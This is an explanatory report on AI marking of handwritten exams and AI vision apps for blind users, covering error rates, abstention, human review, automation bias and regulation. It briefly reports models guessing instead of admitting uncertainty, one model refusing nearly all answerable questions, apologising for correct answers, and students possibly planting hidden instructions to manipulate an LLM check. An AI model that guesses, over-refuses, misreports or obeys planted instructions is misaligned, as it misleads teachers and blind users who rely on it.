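Comparing repeated runs still reveals borderline marks. In the Belgian geometry exam, a teacher could have reviewed only the roughly 3% of decisions that Gemini 3.8 Flash changed between runs, though these were spread across at least half of the scripts.

### A second model

A second model can catch some errors that the first one repeats. *FORUM* (2026) had several models locate objects in images. A location was right 31% of the time when only one model gave it, 60% when two did and 85% when three did. When one model kept giving the same location but the others contradicted it, that location was right only 33% of the time.

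Models also share errors, especially those from the same family. In *FORUM*, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.63 within a family and 0.47 across families. As a rough guide, k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.47, two models are worth about 1.4. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, estimated that 17 vision-language models from eight families behaved like 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the majority was wrong although the best model was right.

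A school that marks with one company's model should choose a second model from another company, and should not treat agreement between the two as proof that a mark is correct. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six questions on which three separately trained models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence while making little use of the image. The researchers searched for such cases, so the six questions don't show how common these cases are.

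### Checks on image quality

Software can measure brightness, sharpness and framing before the model answers. A common sharpness test measures how abruptly values change between neighbouring pixels, because blur smooths out edges. The study of degraded photos recommends a separate check of this kind, since the models' confidence didn't fall on the dark photos.

Garg and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on product photos. It identified 84% of all the products correctly, so its risk was about 16% at full coverage. A strict check that rejected every photo with a flaw would have cut the risk to 1.5%, but it would also have cut coverage to 39% and rejected about 850 photos of products that GPT-4.1 had identified correctly.

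The calculation assumes that the check detects flaws as accurately as the people who labelled these photos. Even a check that accurate could pass a photo of the medicine box with an unreadable decimal point.

### Circuit homework: plausible grades from faulty readings

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both the problem and a remedy on student work in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*. They collected 1,334 handwritten homework solutions from 29 students in an American university course on circuit analysis. The solutions mix equations, explanations and hand-drawn circuits. Experts also prepared near-verbatim transcripts of 513 of the solutions, from 11 students.

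Six models transcribed those 513 solutions, describing the diagrams in words. GPT-5.1 then marked each transcript using the problem, a reference solution and a rubric. It had to find missing steps and mistakes in equations, method, units or calculation, and deduct points for each. Exact agreement means it found the same types of mistake as the expert and deducted the same points.

| Source of the transcript | Transcripts with an error | Reading errors that changed the grading | Exact agreement with the expert |
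|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | None | None | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38% | 8% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 15% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62% | 17% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 18% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 18% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 85% | 20% | 56.9% |

At least four in five reading errors didn't affect the grading, often because the rubric didn't depend on the misread part. A teacher who checked only the grades would have greatly overestimated how well the models had read the pages. These errors could still make feedback on individual steps wrong, or affect grades under a stricter rubric that covers the misread parts.

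The comparison may favour Google's models somewhat. The experts made the reference transcripts by correcting Gemini 2.5 Pro's output, so any mistakes they overlooked would count in its favour. Gemini 2.5 Pro also searched the other transcripts for errors. In a check of 186 transcripts from three other models, it found 296 of the 326 errors a person had marked and wrongly reported 26 others.

Reading the students' work perfectly would not have eliminated GPT-5.1's grading errors. When given the experts' transcripts, the model matched the expert's deductions on only 74.5% of solutions, while a graduate teaching assistant matched them on 81.3%.

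Sun and colleagues tried the remedy on the other 821 solutions, from 18 different students, after summarising the typical reading errors in the 513 solutions. GPT-5.1 marked each new solution and, if it had deducted points, used the summary to look for likely reading errors in the transcript. It rated its confidence in each suspected error as high or low. Solutions with a low-confidence error went to the teaching assistant. GPT-5.1 marked the other suspect solutions again, using a list of the suspected errors. The remaining solutions kept their first marks.

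| Model that read the solutions | Marked by a person | Marked again by GPT-5.1 | Exact agreement before | Exact agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3% | 20.6% | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.4% | 25.1% | 66.9% | 75.8% |

When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reading, only about 27 of the 821 solutions needed a person. Correcting all of them would add at most 3.3 percentage points, so the automatic second marking must have produced the rest of the 4.5-point improvement. When GPT-5.1 did the reading, the second marking produced at least half of the improvement.

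The system referred only 3% of cases to a person, but about a quarter of all the final marks still differed from the expert's in some way. It never rechecked solutions that had received full marks. Sun and colleagues chose this design because reading errors mostly caused undeserved deductions, but over-correction can therefore go unnoticed. Both groups of students had worked on the same 62 problems, so the list of typical errors may be less useful in another course.

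### Guessing as a design choice

A model may have enough information to recognise that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested 11 models on 300 questions about ordinary, unedited photos. Half of the questions could not be answered from the photo, usually because the needed detail was too small or out of sight. The models first received only the photo and the question. In a separate test, they had to say whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image alone.

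| Model | Unanswerable questions declined when asked directly | Unanswerable questions identified when asked to judge | Answerable questions accepted when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

He and Chen suspect that training rewards models for giving answers. They also found that the internal states of two small open models separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, even when the models answered everything. Training the smaller model to first decide explicitly whether to answer raised the share of correct decisions from 57% to 86%.

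AI models wrote and checked the questions, and a person who audited 100 of them fully confirmed 93. The change in behaviour is far too large for labelling errors to explain. Another limitation is that the three commercial models are their makers' smaller, cheaper ones.

Methods meant to reduce hallucination can also suppress abstention. One such method, visual contrastive decoding, scores each possible next token with the original image (c) and with a noisy copy (r), then uses

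score = (1 + α)c − αr

where α sets the strength of the correction. The aim is to penalise answers that the model would give without seeing the picture properly. But "unknown" is also more likely when the picture is noisy, so the formula penalises that too. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, found that nine open models using this method abstained only three times in 21,816 answers about food photos.

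Zhang and colleagues proposed a version that also scores each token with an instruction allowing the model to abstain (g):

score = g + α(c − r)

The instruction now has its full effect, whatever the strength of the visual correction. The test used 512 photos and questions from blind people, 166 of which were unanswerable, and gave credit for both correct answers and justified abstentions. The two variants beat the best existing method for each model by an average of 7.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

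Leading models also differ greatly in how readily they guess on factual questions, which involve no images. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by an independent firm, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For GPT-6.2 Astra it was 59%, according to the firm's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*

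A model that answers more questions correctly doesn't necessarily make fewer errors. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, but its net score of 46 (correct minus incorrect answers) implies that it got 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and fewer than 5% wrong, which is safer when the question is about a dose. These rates may not carry over to photos, where a model has to recognise that it can't see something, rather than that it doesn't know the answer.

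### The cost of declining too often

A model can score perfectly on unanswerable questions by refusing to answer anything. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA correctly rejected 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, but it also called almost all the answerable ones unanswerable. Developers therefore have to report how often a model rejects each kind of question.

The balance also depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. Such questions made up half of He and Chen's test, but only about 12% of the questions in the GPT-4o diary study. Suppose a blind person asks 100 questions, about 12 of them unanswerable, and the models behave as they did in He and Chen's test. Having Claude Haiku 4.5 judge each photo first would prevent about 10 guesses but turn away about 51 more questions that the photos could answer. With GPT-5.4 mini, it would prevent about nine guesses and turn away about nine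 answerable questions. Real questions may be easier to judge than the test questions, which the researchers selected for difficulty.

When a marking system abstains, a teacher can mark the script in a few minutes, but a blind person whose app abstains may live alone and have nobody to ask, or may not want a stranger to see a bank letter. Chow's rule can take this into account by including a penalty, a, for getting no answer. The system should then answer whenever p is greater than τ − a. If τ = 0.9 and a = 0.2, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%.

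A lower threshold for answering makes sense when someone needs to tell soup from beans, since a wrong guess spoils a meal. It is much harder to justify for a medication dose, because a wrong dose is just as dangerous when the person has nobody else to ask.

An app can also abstain on part of an answer. The method in *Look Again Before You Abstain* splits a response into separate claims and keeps only those with enough support. With the medicine box, the app could give the brand name, say that it can't tell whether the strength is 2.5 or 25 mg, and ask for a closer photo of that line. The user would still learn which medicine it is and know what to ask a pharmacist.

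## Human review of machine-awarded marks

When a marking system passes a doubtful script to a teacher, the student benefits only if the teacher gives the right mark. That may depend on whether the teacher has already seen the machine's mark. The selection of scripts for review also matters, because errors on the others stand unless somebody complains.

### Five ways to organise the review

The model can suggest a mark for every script and leave a teacher to confirm or change it. A teacher who checks each script carefully could catch any kind of error. But the teacher sees the suggested mark before forming an opinion, and so may not read the scan closely enough to notice that the model misread a student's x = 9 as x = 8.

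In independent second marking, the teacher marks the scan without seeing the machine's mark, and software then compares the two. The misread x = 9 would show up as a difference. The comparison misses errors that both the teacher and the machine make. It also raises many false alarms, because qualified markers often disagree, so a school has to decide how large a difference should send a script to a third marker.

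People have less marking to do if they check only the scripts near the pass mark. If they check every script whose machine mark is within w marks of it, a script outside that band can have the wrong result only if the machine's error is larger than w, because the correct mark lies on the other side of the pass mark. With a pass mark of 20 and a band of three marks, a teacher would check a script that got 19 and deserved 22, but not one that got 15 and deserved 24. Also checking scripts on which the model's reported confidence is low can catch some of these large errors. Sapkota and Murshed propose a related step for whole exams, in which software compares borderline answers after the first round of marking and gives the instructor a queue in order of priority.

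A random audit in which people re-mark 5% of scripts leaves about 95% of the wrong marks uncorrected. Its purpose is to estimate how common errors are and to reveal faults that affect many students. It can do both only if the auditors mark independently.

Appeals take the least staff time, because a person rereads only the scripts students complain about. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) reports that a significant proportion of appeals against AI grades led to a change. That proportion is not the error rate for all AI grades, since students mostly appeal when they suspect a mistake. Like the self-review that Grabowski planned, appeals miss errors that students don't notice or that work in their favour.

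The next table compares the teacher time needed for 1,000 scripts, assuming that marking one without help takes five minutes, or 83 hours for all of them. The five minutes, the 5% audit rate and the 2% appeal rate are invented. The first row uses the 23% saving that Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) measured in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*.

| Arrangement | Main errors missed | Teacher time |
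|---|---|---|
| Machine suggests, teacher confirms | Errors the teacher accepts because the machine suggested them | 64 hours |
| Independent second marking of every script | Errors that teacher and machine share | 83 hours, plus time to settle differences |
| Independent marking of the 30% nearest the pass mark | Large errors, and errors at other grade boundaries | 25 hours |
| Independent marking of a random 5% | Most individual errors | 4 hours |
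| Appeals from 2% of students | Errors in students' favour or that they don't notice | Under 2 hours, plus administration |

If a teacher also marks every script independently of the machine, teachers do as much marking as before in a school that used one teacher per script, and half as much in a school that used two.

A teacher can also mark the work first, and the school can flag it for a second look if the machine's mark is very different. The University of Cambridge describes this use of AI for essays. The systems in that research pulled marks towards the middle, so unless the school corrected for this, most of the flagged essays would be the strongest and weakest ones, even when the teacher was right.

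### Automation bias in marking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested one part of it on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher read one student's answers to an exercise, with a list of which of the five answers were correct, and saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Half the teachers read work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the rest read work with one correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the suggested mark came from a colleague and told the others that it came from an AI system. Each teacher then gave a mark.

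The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the correct mark. A teacher who left the machine's mark of 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Suggested mark | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 3 points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' marks stayed further from the correct mark if they thought the suggestion came from AI. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or about a 14% larger error. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which gives their headline figure of a 22% larger error.

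When the suggested mark was too generous, there was no significant difference between the two labels. The interval is wide, from 0.63 points in the AI's favour to 0.41 against it, so the label could still have had some effect. Whichever label the 5 carried, teachers ended up further from the correct mark than when the suggested mark was too harsh. That is worrying if a system's errors mostly favour the student, as Gemini 3 Flash's did in the two university courses.

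Every group in the experiment saw a suggested mark, so the experiment measures the effect of the AI label but cannot show how much of the remaining error came from seeing a mark at all. Some of that error may have come from teachers who dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10. The task was also unusually easy, because the list made the right mark nearly obvious. Teachers might check less if they had to decipher handwriting and finish 100 scripts, although Goulas and colleagues point out that uncertainty could also make them rely more on their own judgement.

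The effect seemed larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between some of these groups were uncertain. The researchers attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. This explanation is the weakest part of the study, because teachers rated competence after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the supposed colleague as more able than the AI.

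Experiments in medicine suggest how large the effect of wrong advice can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures don't carry over to marking, but a school could create similar conditions by trying a tool on easy scripts first.

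In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, participants gave about equal weight to their own earlier judgement and the AI's advice when making their final estimates. If a teacher would have given a script 8 and the machine gave it 5, the same weighting would produce a mark of about 6.5. Participants moved towards the advice whether it was better or worse than their own estimate, and they moved further under time pressure.

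A school can test how well teachers catch errors by planting wrong marks among the machine's suggested marks, then correcting any the teachers miss before students get their results. If the machine is wrong on 5% of scripts and teachers catch 60% of the planted errors, about 2% of scripts would still have a wrong mark after review, provided that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

### A working review process for handwritten mathematics

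Vanhoyweghen and colleagues ran a complete system of this kind in two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Students took six supervised ten-minute tests, each with two handwritten exercises. Together, the tests could add at most one point to an exam grade out of 20, so a wrong mark had little effect on a student's grade.

The process had these steps:

1. Students wrote inside two printed boxes and filled in bubbles for their student number. Staff scanned the sheets in bulk.
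2. Software cut out the answer boxes and removed everything that could identify the student. Staff checked the student numbers by hand, because the software sometimes misread faint or half-filled bubbles.
3. GPT-5.1 received the image of each answer with the question, a worked solution and a detailed marking scheme. It marked every answer five times.
4. Software took the highest of the five marks as the provisional one and flagged answers whose marks varied a lot.
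5. An instructor looked at the image, the five marks, the flag and the model's reasoning, then accepted or changed the provisional mark. Every answer went through this step.

The researchers chose the highest mark because they considered undermarking worse for students than overmarking, so the method is somewhat lenient. If the five marks vary like draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest will on average be about 1.16σ above the mean. With a standard deviation of half a mark, that adds nearly 0.6 marks. The highest mark is also the one most likely to be an outlier, which the instructor has to notice.

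Six experienced graders marked sets of 30 answers with and without the model's help to measure the time it saved. For each question, one grader started with the model's marks and another without them. Everyone first practised on 15 other answers. Marking with the model took 23.3% less time on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 40.5%, so the true saving could be negligible or large. In two of the twelve comparisons, marking took longer with the model. The paper's introduction gives the saving as 16% and doesn't explain the difference.

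Those timings exclude the work of writing the marking scheme, which took repeated revision. An early version gave four points out of ten for factorising, and the model awarded them for any factorisation on the page, even one unrelated to the problem. The final scheme had small steps worth two or three points each and listed acceptable alternative methods. A lecturer with 30 students could easily spend more time writing such a scheme than the model saves, but one with 600 students probably wouldn't.

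About 3% of the comparisons between a grader and GPT-5.1 showed a disagreement larger than any between two graders. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues present these as the cases that human review is meant to catch. But the figure doesn't measure how many errors remained after review, because a wrong mark that the grader accepted counts as agreement.

The flags were little help in finding errors because no threshold for variation between the five marks reliably separated harmless differences from real mistakes. An instructor therefore had to check everything. This is consistent with the evidence that models often repeat their errors.

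The model's marks also seemed to influence the graders. When graders could see them, the typical difference between a grader's mark and the model's shrank, but the average difference hardly changed. Graders moved closer to the model on ordinary answers, while the few large disagreements remained. The researchers interpreted this as anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it.

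This affects how to interpret the study's agreement figures. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.91 between the model and graders who had seen its marks, and from 0.70 to 0.96 between two people marking unaided. Agreement with the model was often the closer of the two, which the paper treats as evidence of quality, but agreement with a mark that a grader has just seen is weak evidence. Marking done without the model's help provides better evidence. In that condition, graders typically differed from GPT-5.1 by one point out of ten, the same as from each other.

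The graders did not always defer to the model, however. On one question, both applied a requirement that was missing from the marking scheme, and one grader's kappa with the model dropped to 0.50.

### New Zealand's literacy exam

New Zealand has the best-documented live scheme for human oversight of machine marking. Its system, Automated Text Scoring, scores typed essays, so it does not have to read handwriting or photographs, but the oversight problem is the same as for vision-language models.

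The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) uses the system for a writing test that is part of the literacy requirement for the country's main school qualification. Each student writes two pieces, and the system scores each one out of 16, giving 0 to 4 for each of accuracy, content, language and structure. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* explains that schools wanted results sooner so they could help students before their next attempt. In 2025, results arrived 3.5 to 4.5 weeks earlier than in 2024, which NZQA attributes partly to other process improvements.

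In the May 2025 round, 43 experienced markers who could not see the machine's scores marked 20,128 students' responses, over 36% of the total and about 470 per marker. According to NZQA, the selection focused on the boundary between passing and failing, where a small error can change a student's result and where machine and human scores agreed less well. The markers also took every response that the system had flagged as low-confidence, such as very short or repetitive ones. If either of a student's two pieces was selected, they marked both.

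The machine and the markers gave exactly the same score on 64.9% of the rubric elements and were within one point on 99.3%. NZQA's target for agreement within one point was 90%, which was not demanding because scores in this round ran from 1 to 4 (later rounds used 0 to 4). A program that gave every response a 3 would have been more than one point off only where the markers gave a 1.

NZQA later moved to a new model, which it tried out in September 2025 and used for live marking in May 2026. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) assessed the model for the authority in August. By then people were marking about 16,500 scripts, or 30% of the total, again without seeing the machine's scores. These were roughly 5,500 scripts with a low-confidence or safety flag, about 10,000 near the pass mark, and up to 1,000 to which the machine had given unusually low or high scores.

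In May 2026, machine and human marks agreed exactly on 79.6% of rubric elements but on only 40.1% of the totals for a piece of writing. This is about the rate expected if mismatches on the four elements were independent (0.796⁴ ≈ 40%). The totals were within one point in 84.5% of cases, and kappa was 0.872. Machine totals averaged 0.29 points below human ones. Marks on a single element differed by two or more points in about 254 of 129,624 cases.

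Dong and Darr judged the system fit for continued use, but their counts show that it tends to pull marks towards 3, the usual score. Human markers gave a 2 for content 4,081 times, and the machine gave 52% of those pieces a 3. It also gave a 3 to 48% of the pieces that people had given a 4. Some of this would happen even with a perfect machine, because human marks contain errors too. But the pull towards 3 helps to explain why the agreement looks so good. For content on the first question of the first week, giving everyone a 3 would have matched the markers 77% of the time, compared with 83% for the real system.

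The machine also distinguished poorly between different aspects of writing. Its scores for content, language and structure correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the human scores. A student with good ideas in a muddled order may therefore get a fair total but misleading information about what to improve.

The review found no sign that the machine added a substantial bias against any group. The gaps in its scores differed from the gaps in the human scores by less than 0.06 points, whether the comparison was between boys and girls, Māori and other students, Pacific and other students, or schools with different levels of disadvantage. The review's May 2026 figures for exact agreement by level of disadvantage need correcting. They range from 70% to 74% across all three levels, which is impossible if the overall figure was 79.6%. They fit the September 2025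 round much better.

Dong and Darr suggested several changes to the human marking, including letting software remove blank responses, 1,360 of which had gone into the low-confidence group in the second round of 2025. They also pointed out that the low-confidence check might miss students who copied out the question or the marking criteria. Because a language model runs that check, students might try to manipulate it with instructions hidden in their writing.

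Their most debatable suggestion is to reduce human marking of the 10,000 scripts near the pass mark, because people and the machine agreed closely on them. People would either mark fewer of these scripts or review the machine's scores instead of marking independently. Reviewing would save time, but markers would see the machine's score on scripts where a single point can decide whether a student passes. High agreement would also become weaker evidence that the machine is reliable, since it may mean only that markers accept the scores they see. NZQA would then find it harder to notice if a later model got worse. Marking fewer scripts, but still independently, would avoid both problems.

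### Why a selected sample cannot give the overall error rate

The agreement figures cover the scripts that NZQA selected for checking. Dong and Darr warn against treating the figures as estimates for all responses, but NZQA quotes them on its web page without this warning.

Let s be the share of scripts that people mark, e the machine's error rate on those scripts, and u its error rate on the rest. The overall rate is

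s × e + (1 − s) × u

In May 2026, humans marked about 30% of the scripts. On 15.5% of those, or about 4.7% of all scripts, the machine's total was more than one point away from the human one. Counting differences of that size as errors, the overall error rate was about 6% if the rate among the other scripts was 2%, and about 15% if it was 15%. No human marked the other scripts, so it is unclear which estimate is closer.

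We can reasonably expect u to be lower than e if the scripts NZQA picked for checking were in fact the hardest to score. But an essay far from the pass mark that the machine scored with high confidence, yet got wrong by several points, would be in the unchecked 70%.

Marking more scripts near the pass mark wouldn't help, since u would remain unknown. Statisticians can correct for uneven selection if every script had some chance of being chosen. If yᵢ is 1 when the machine was wrong on script i and 0 when it was right, πᵢ is that script's chance of selection, and N is the number of scripts, the estimate is

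(1/N) Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

with the sum taken over the scripts that people marked. A script with a one-in-40 chance of selection stands for 40 scripts. Most of the unchecked scripts had no chance at all, and dividing by zero is impossible.

Dong and Darr advised NZQA to consider having people mark an additional random sample of about 500 to 1,000 scripts. The sample would be most informative if it were drawn from scripts that people would not otherwise mark. If the machine was wrong on 5% of them, a sample of 1,000 would estimate the overall error rate to within about one percentage point. This would add about 6% to the number of scripts that people mark.

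Selection also makes it hard to compare rounds. Exact agreement rose from 64.9% in May 2025 to 72.7% in the second round that year and 79.6% in May 2026. Dong and Darr believe retraining helped, and it may well have, but the three rounds used different questions and different rules for choosing scripts. The first also used a different model and a shorter scale. If NZQA had included fewer hard scripts, agreement would have risen even if the machine had not improved.

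### The IELTS penalty

In June 2026, Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000 for wrong results in IELTS, an English test that people take for university entrance and visas. According to Ofqual, the software compared typed answers with a list that human experts had set in advance, and it involved no machine learning.

Ofqual's *Notice of a monetary penalty in respect of Cambridge English* reports that the software was supposed to ignore accents on letters, but that in certain circumstances it gave a correct answer no mark because it contained an accent. FE Week's *Cambridge fined 875k for automated test blunder* describes a second fault, which put answer keys in the wrong order between two systems.

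Between August 2023 and September 2025, the software wrongly marked 93,865 responses in the on-screen listening and reading papers. This gave 62,794 people a wrong result for one of those papers, and 21,717 of them a wrong overall score. Nearly all the overall corrections raised the score, by half a point on a scale from 0 to 9, but 1,115 people had their score lowered. Cambridge English spent more than £6 million on corrections, compensation and prevention, far more than the fine.

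Cambridge English found the problem only when it updated its error-monitoring system. In the two years before that, no complaint had led it to the fault. A test-taker who gets only a total score for the listening paper can't tell that the software rejected a correct answer. Running the software again would not have revealed the fault, because fixed rules give the same wrong mark every time.

A random audit probably would have exposed the errors, provided the auditors compared the answers with a correct key themselves rather than confirming the software's marks. About 0.8% of the 7.7 million tests taken in that period had a wrong result. If the errors were spread evenly, a random sample of 500 tests would have had a 98% chance of including at least one.

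The fine shows that a regulator will hold an exam provider responsible for its software's mistakes, but it doesn't show how often AI makes them.

### Rules in England and the European Union

In England, AI may not be the sole marker of a regulated qualification. According to the main text of Ofqual's January 2026 working paper, this rule also bars AI from being the primary marker, because of the requirement for human judgement and the risks of bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency. New Zealand's scheme would probably break the rule, because most scripts receive only a machine score.

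Ofqual supports work on using AI for quality assurance, such as checking human marks or spotting unusual answers. It leaves open how much human involvement is enough for accountability, and it acknowledges that it is difficult to add human review without losing the time AI saves. It also warns that exam boards could lose expertise if people do less marking, which would leave fewer people able to tell when the machine was wrong.

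The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to override its output and must remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. A school or university using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a teacher with 20 seconds per script and no power to change a mark would not qualify.

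The Act exempts some systems with limited influence on decisions from its strictest rules. One example is software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. Using AI to check a teacher's marks may therefore be exempt, while using it to produce the marks generally would not be.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027, so a school should confirm which date is in force.

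### Does a machine's mark count as academic judgement?

People in Britain also disagree about whether a machine's mark is an academic judgement, which affects students' right to challenge it. In England and Wales, the law prevents the independent body that handles university students' complaints from considering academic judgement. It can consider whether a university followed its own procedures, but not whether an essay deserved 58 or 62. If a machine's mark is not an academic judgement, the body may be able to consider complaints about the mark itself.

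When a student in England asks for a review of marking on a school exam, the reviewer is supposed to correct errors, not to replace one reasonable judgement with another. This rule assumes that somebody exercised judgement in awarding the original mark.

The argument against counting a machine's mark starts with who makes the decision. Ofqual describes marking as a trained expert applying academic judgement, and says language models lack the capacity for human-like judgement. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the essay research, people judge each essay on its merits, while AI marks are based on statistical predictions.

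However, the judgement can be seen as the academics' own, because they write the rubric, test the model and decide to accept its marks. The IELTS software worked on that principle, since human experts decided in advance which answers were correct. The argument is strong when almost nothing remains to be decided during marking, as with Grabowski's single letters in a printed table. It is much weaker for a half-finished proof by an unexpected method, because nobody judged it in advance.

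A teacher who confirms a machine's mark without reading the script has not judged the work, even though a qualified person has formally approved the mark. A university that wanted to defend a mark confirmed by a teacher would need records showing that its markers read the work and sometimes overruled the machine. An independent mark, entered before the teacher saw the machine's, would be stronger evidence.

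## How blind users check answers and get human help

The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a marking system be able to override it. A blind person using an app at home can reject any answer, but often can't see the evidence for doing so. Blind people can check answers in other ways, which work much better for some questions than for others.

### Touch, sound and prior knowledge

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 people, 25 of them blind, in September and October 2023. All 26 used Seeing AI and only seven used Be My AI, so most of their experiences were with software older than today's vision-language models.

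Many of the blind users checked answers by handling the object. One could tell beans from corn by shaking the can. Another felt the cellophane on a package that the app had described as possibly an ice pop, and recognised three ears of corn. A third rejected "light blue" as the colour of a dress shirt after recognising the fabric of the lavender one. Hong and Kacorri (2024) point out in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* that touch and smell don't help with things out of reach.

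People also compared answers with what they already knew. One participant tried Be My AI in a bar they often visited, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Several deliberately tested an app on familiar things to learn where it went wrong. They avoided questions whose answers they couldn't check, such as whether a shirt had a stain.

Checks like these are weakest when the person knows least about the object, and a box of 2.5 mg tablets may feel exactly like a box of 25 mg tablets.

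When apps misread printed text, the errors used to be easier to catch because they looked like errors. Participants knew that "dot corn" in a web address meant "dot com" and that "Heetos" were Cheetos. But a mistake could also be fluent, as when Seeing AI told one participant that paperwork was due on October 1st, when the "10/01" on the page meant 10 January. Vision-language models nearly always write fluently, even when they misread. Four of them, for example, turned "cirto" into "grito". Users of the newer apps have therefore probably lost this warning sign.

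### Second photos, second apps and sighted people

Blind users who doubt an answer often take another photo. This is better than asking again about the same photo, since a new angle may bring a hidden word into view. But it won't help if the model bases its answer on what such photos usually show instead of what this one shows.

Others try a second app. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' interviews had photographed a room, and one app reported a clock where another reported a hat. At least one app was wrong, but the conflict didn't show which. Another participant knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but couldn't check with Seeing AI because the buttons had symbols instead of words. A second app can also have the same limitation as the first. Neither Seeing AI nor Envision AI could read Korean for a participant who needed it.

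The most convincing checks relied on evidence outside the photo. When Be My AI read out the extension number of one participant's work phone, the participant dialled it and reached the school counsellor's line. Another participant looked up unfamiliar brand names online to see whether they existed.

Challenging the app's answers was a less reliable way to check them. Be My AI called one participant's white cane a hiking pole, and kept calling it that after the participant asked whether it was a white cane. It apologised when told that the extension number was wrong, but a model may also apologise for a correct answer, so an apology is weak evidence of an error.

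Participants planned to ask trusted sighted people about important matters and asked whoever was nearby about small ones. One checked a shirt's colour with the driver on the way to university. Another compared the app's readings with what a sighted partner saw and learned that the app did badly on colourful packaging. From then on, the participant could allow for this without the partner's help.

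### How many errors people catch

Most of these accounts come from people who noticed that something was wrong. To find out how often people don't notice, Hong and Kacorri ran an experiment in the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. The participants picked up 15 grocery products one at a time and photographed each with an app that named it. They then said whether they thought the name was right and how sure they were. Each participant went through the products twice, for a total of 30 trials.

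The app used an older image classifier, not a vision-language model. It could only choose one of the 15 names or say "Don't know", in which case the participant took another photo. When it gave a name, it was right 76% of the time. The table shows the results for an average participant, and the paper's figures for these add up to slightly less than 30 trials.

| | App was right | App was wrong |
|---|---|---|
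| Participant accepted the name | 21.8 | 3.7 |
| Participant rejected the name | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Participants caught 49% of the errors on average. Checking was still worthwhile, since about 24% of all the names were wrong, but only about 14% of the names participants accepted were wrong.

Blind users' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were certain or very certain about 90% of the correct names they accepted and 84% of the wrong ones. A name they accepted with certainty therefore had about an 86% chance of being right, compared with 79% for one they accepted with doubts.

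Many of the errors people missed were probably mix-ups between similar products, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, which come in cans of the same shape and weight. Chicken broth and diced tomatoes were easier to tell apart because broth sloshes. When the app identified a can of sparkling water as apricot, one participant had no reason to doubt it until the app identified the mango can as apricot too.

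Participants decided faster with practice, taking 6.8 seconds in the first round and 4.2 in the second, but they didn't get better at catching errors. They caught 51% of the errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Even so, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

The 49% figure could be too high or too low for today's apps. The participants knew they were looking for errors, but in daily life many don't look. Hong and Kacorri also asked them about the apps they used regularly. In nine of the 20 pairings of a participant with an app, the participant never checked the output. One said of Seeing AI, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". On the other hand, current models give more than an object's name, so users have more details to compare with the object, but Hong and Kacorri suspect that longer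 descriptions make errors harder to find.

### Showing where descriptions disagree

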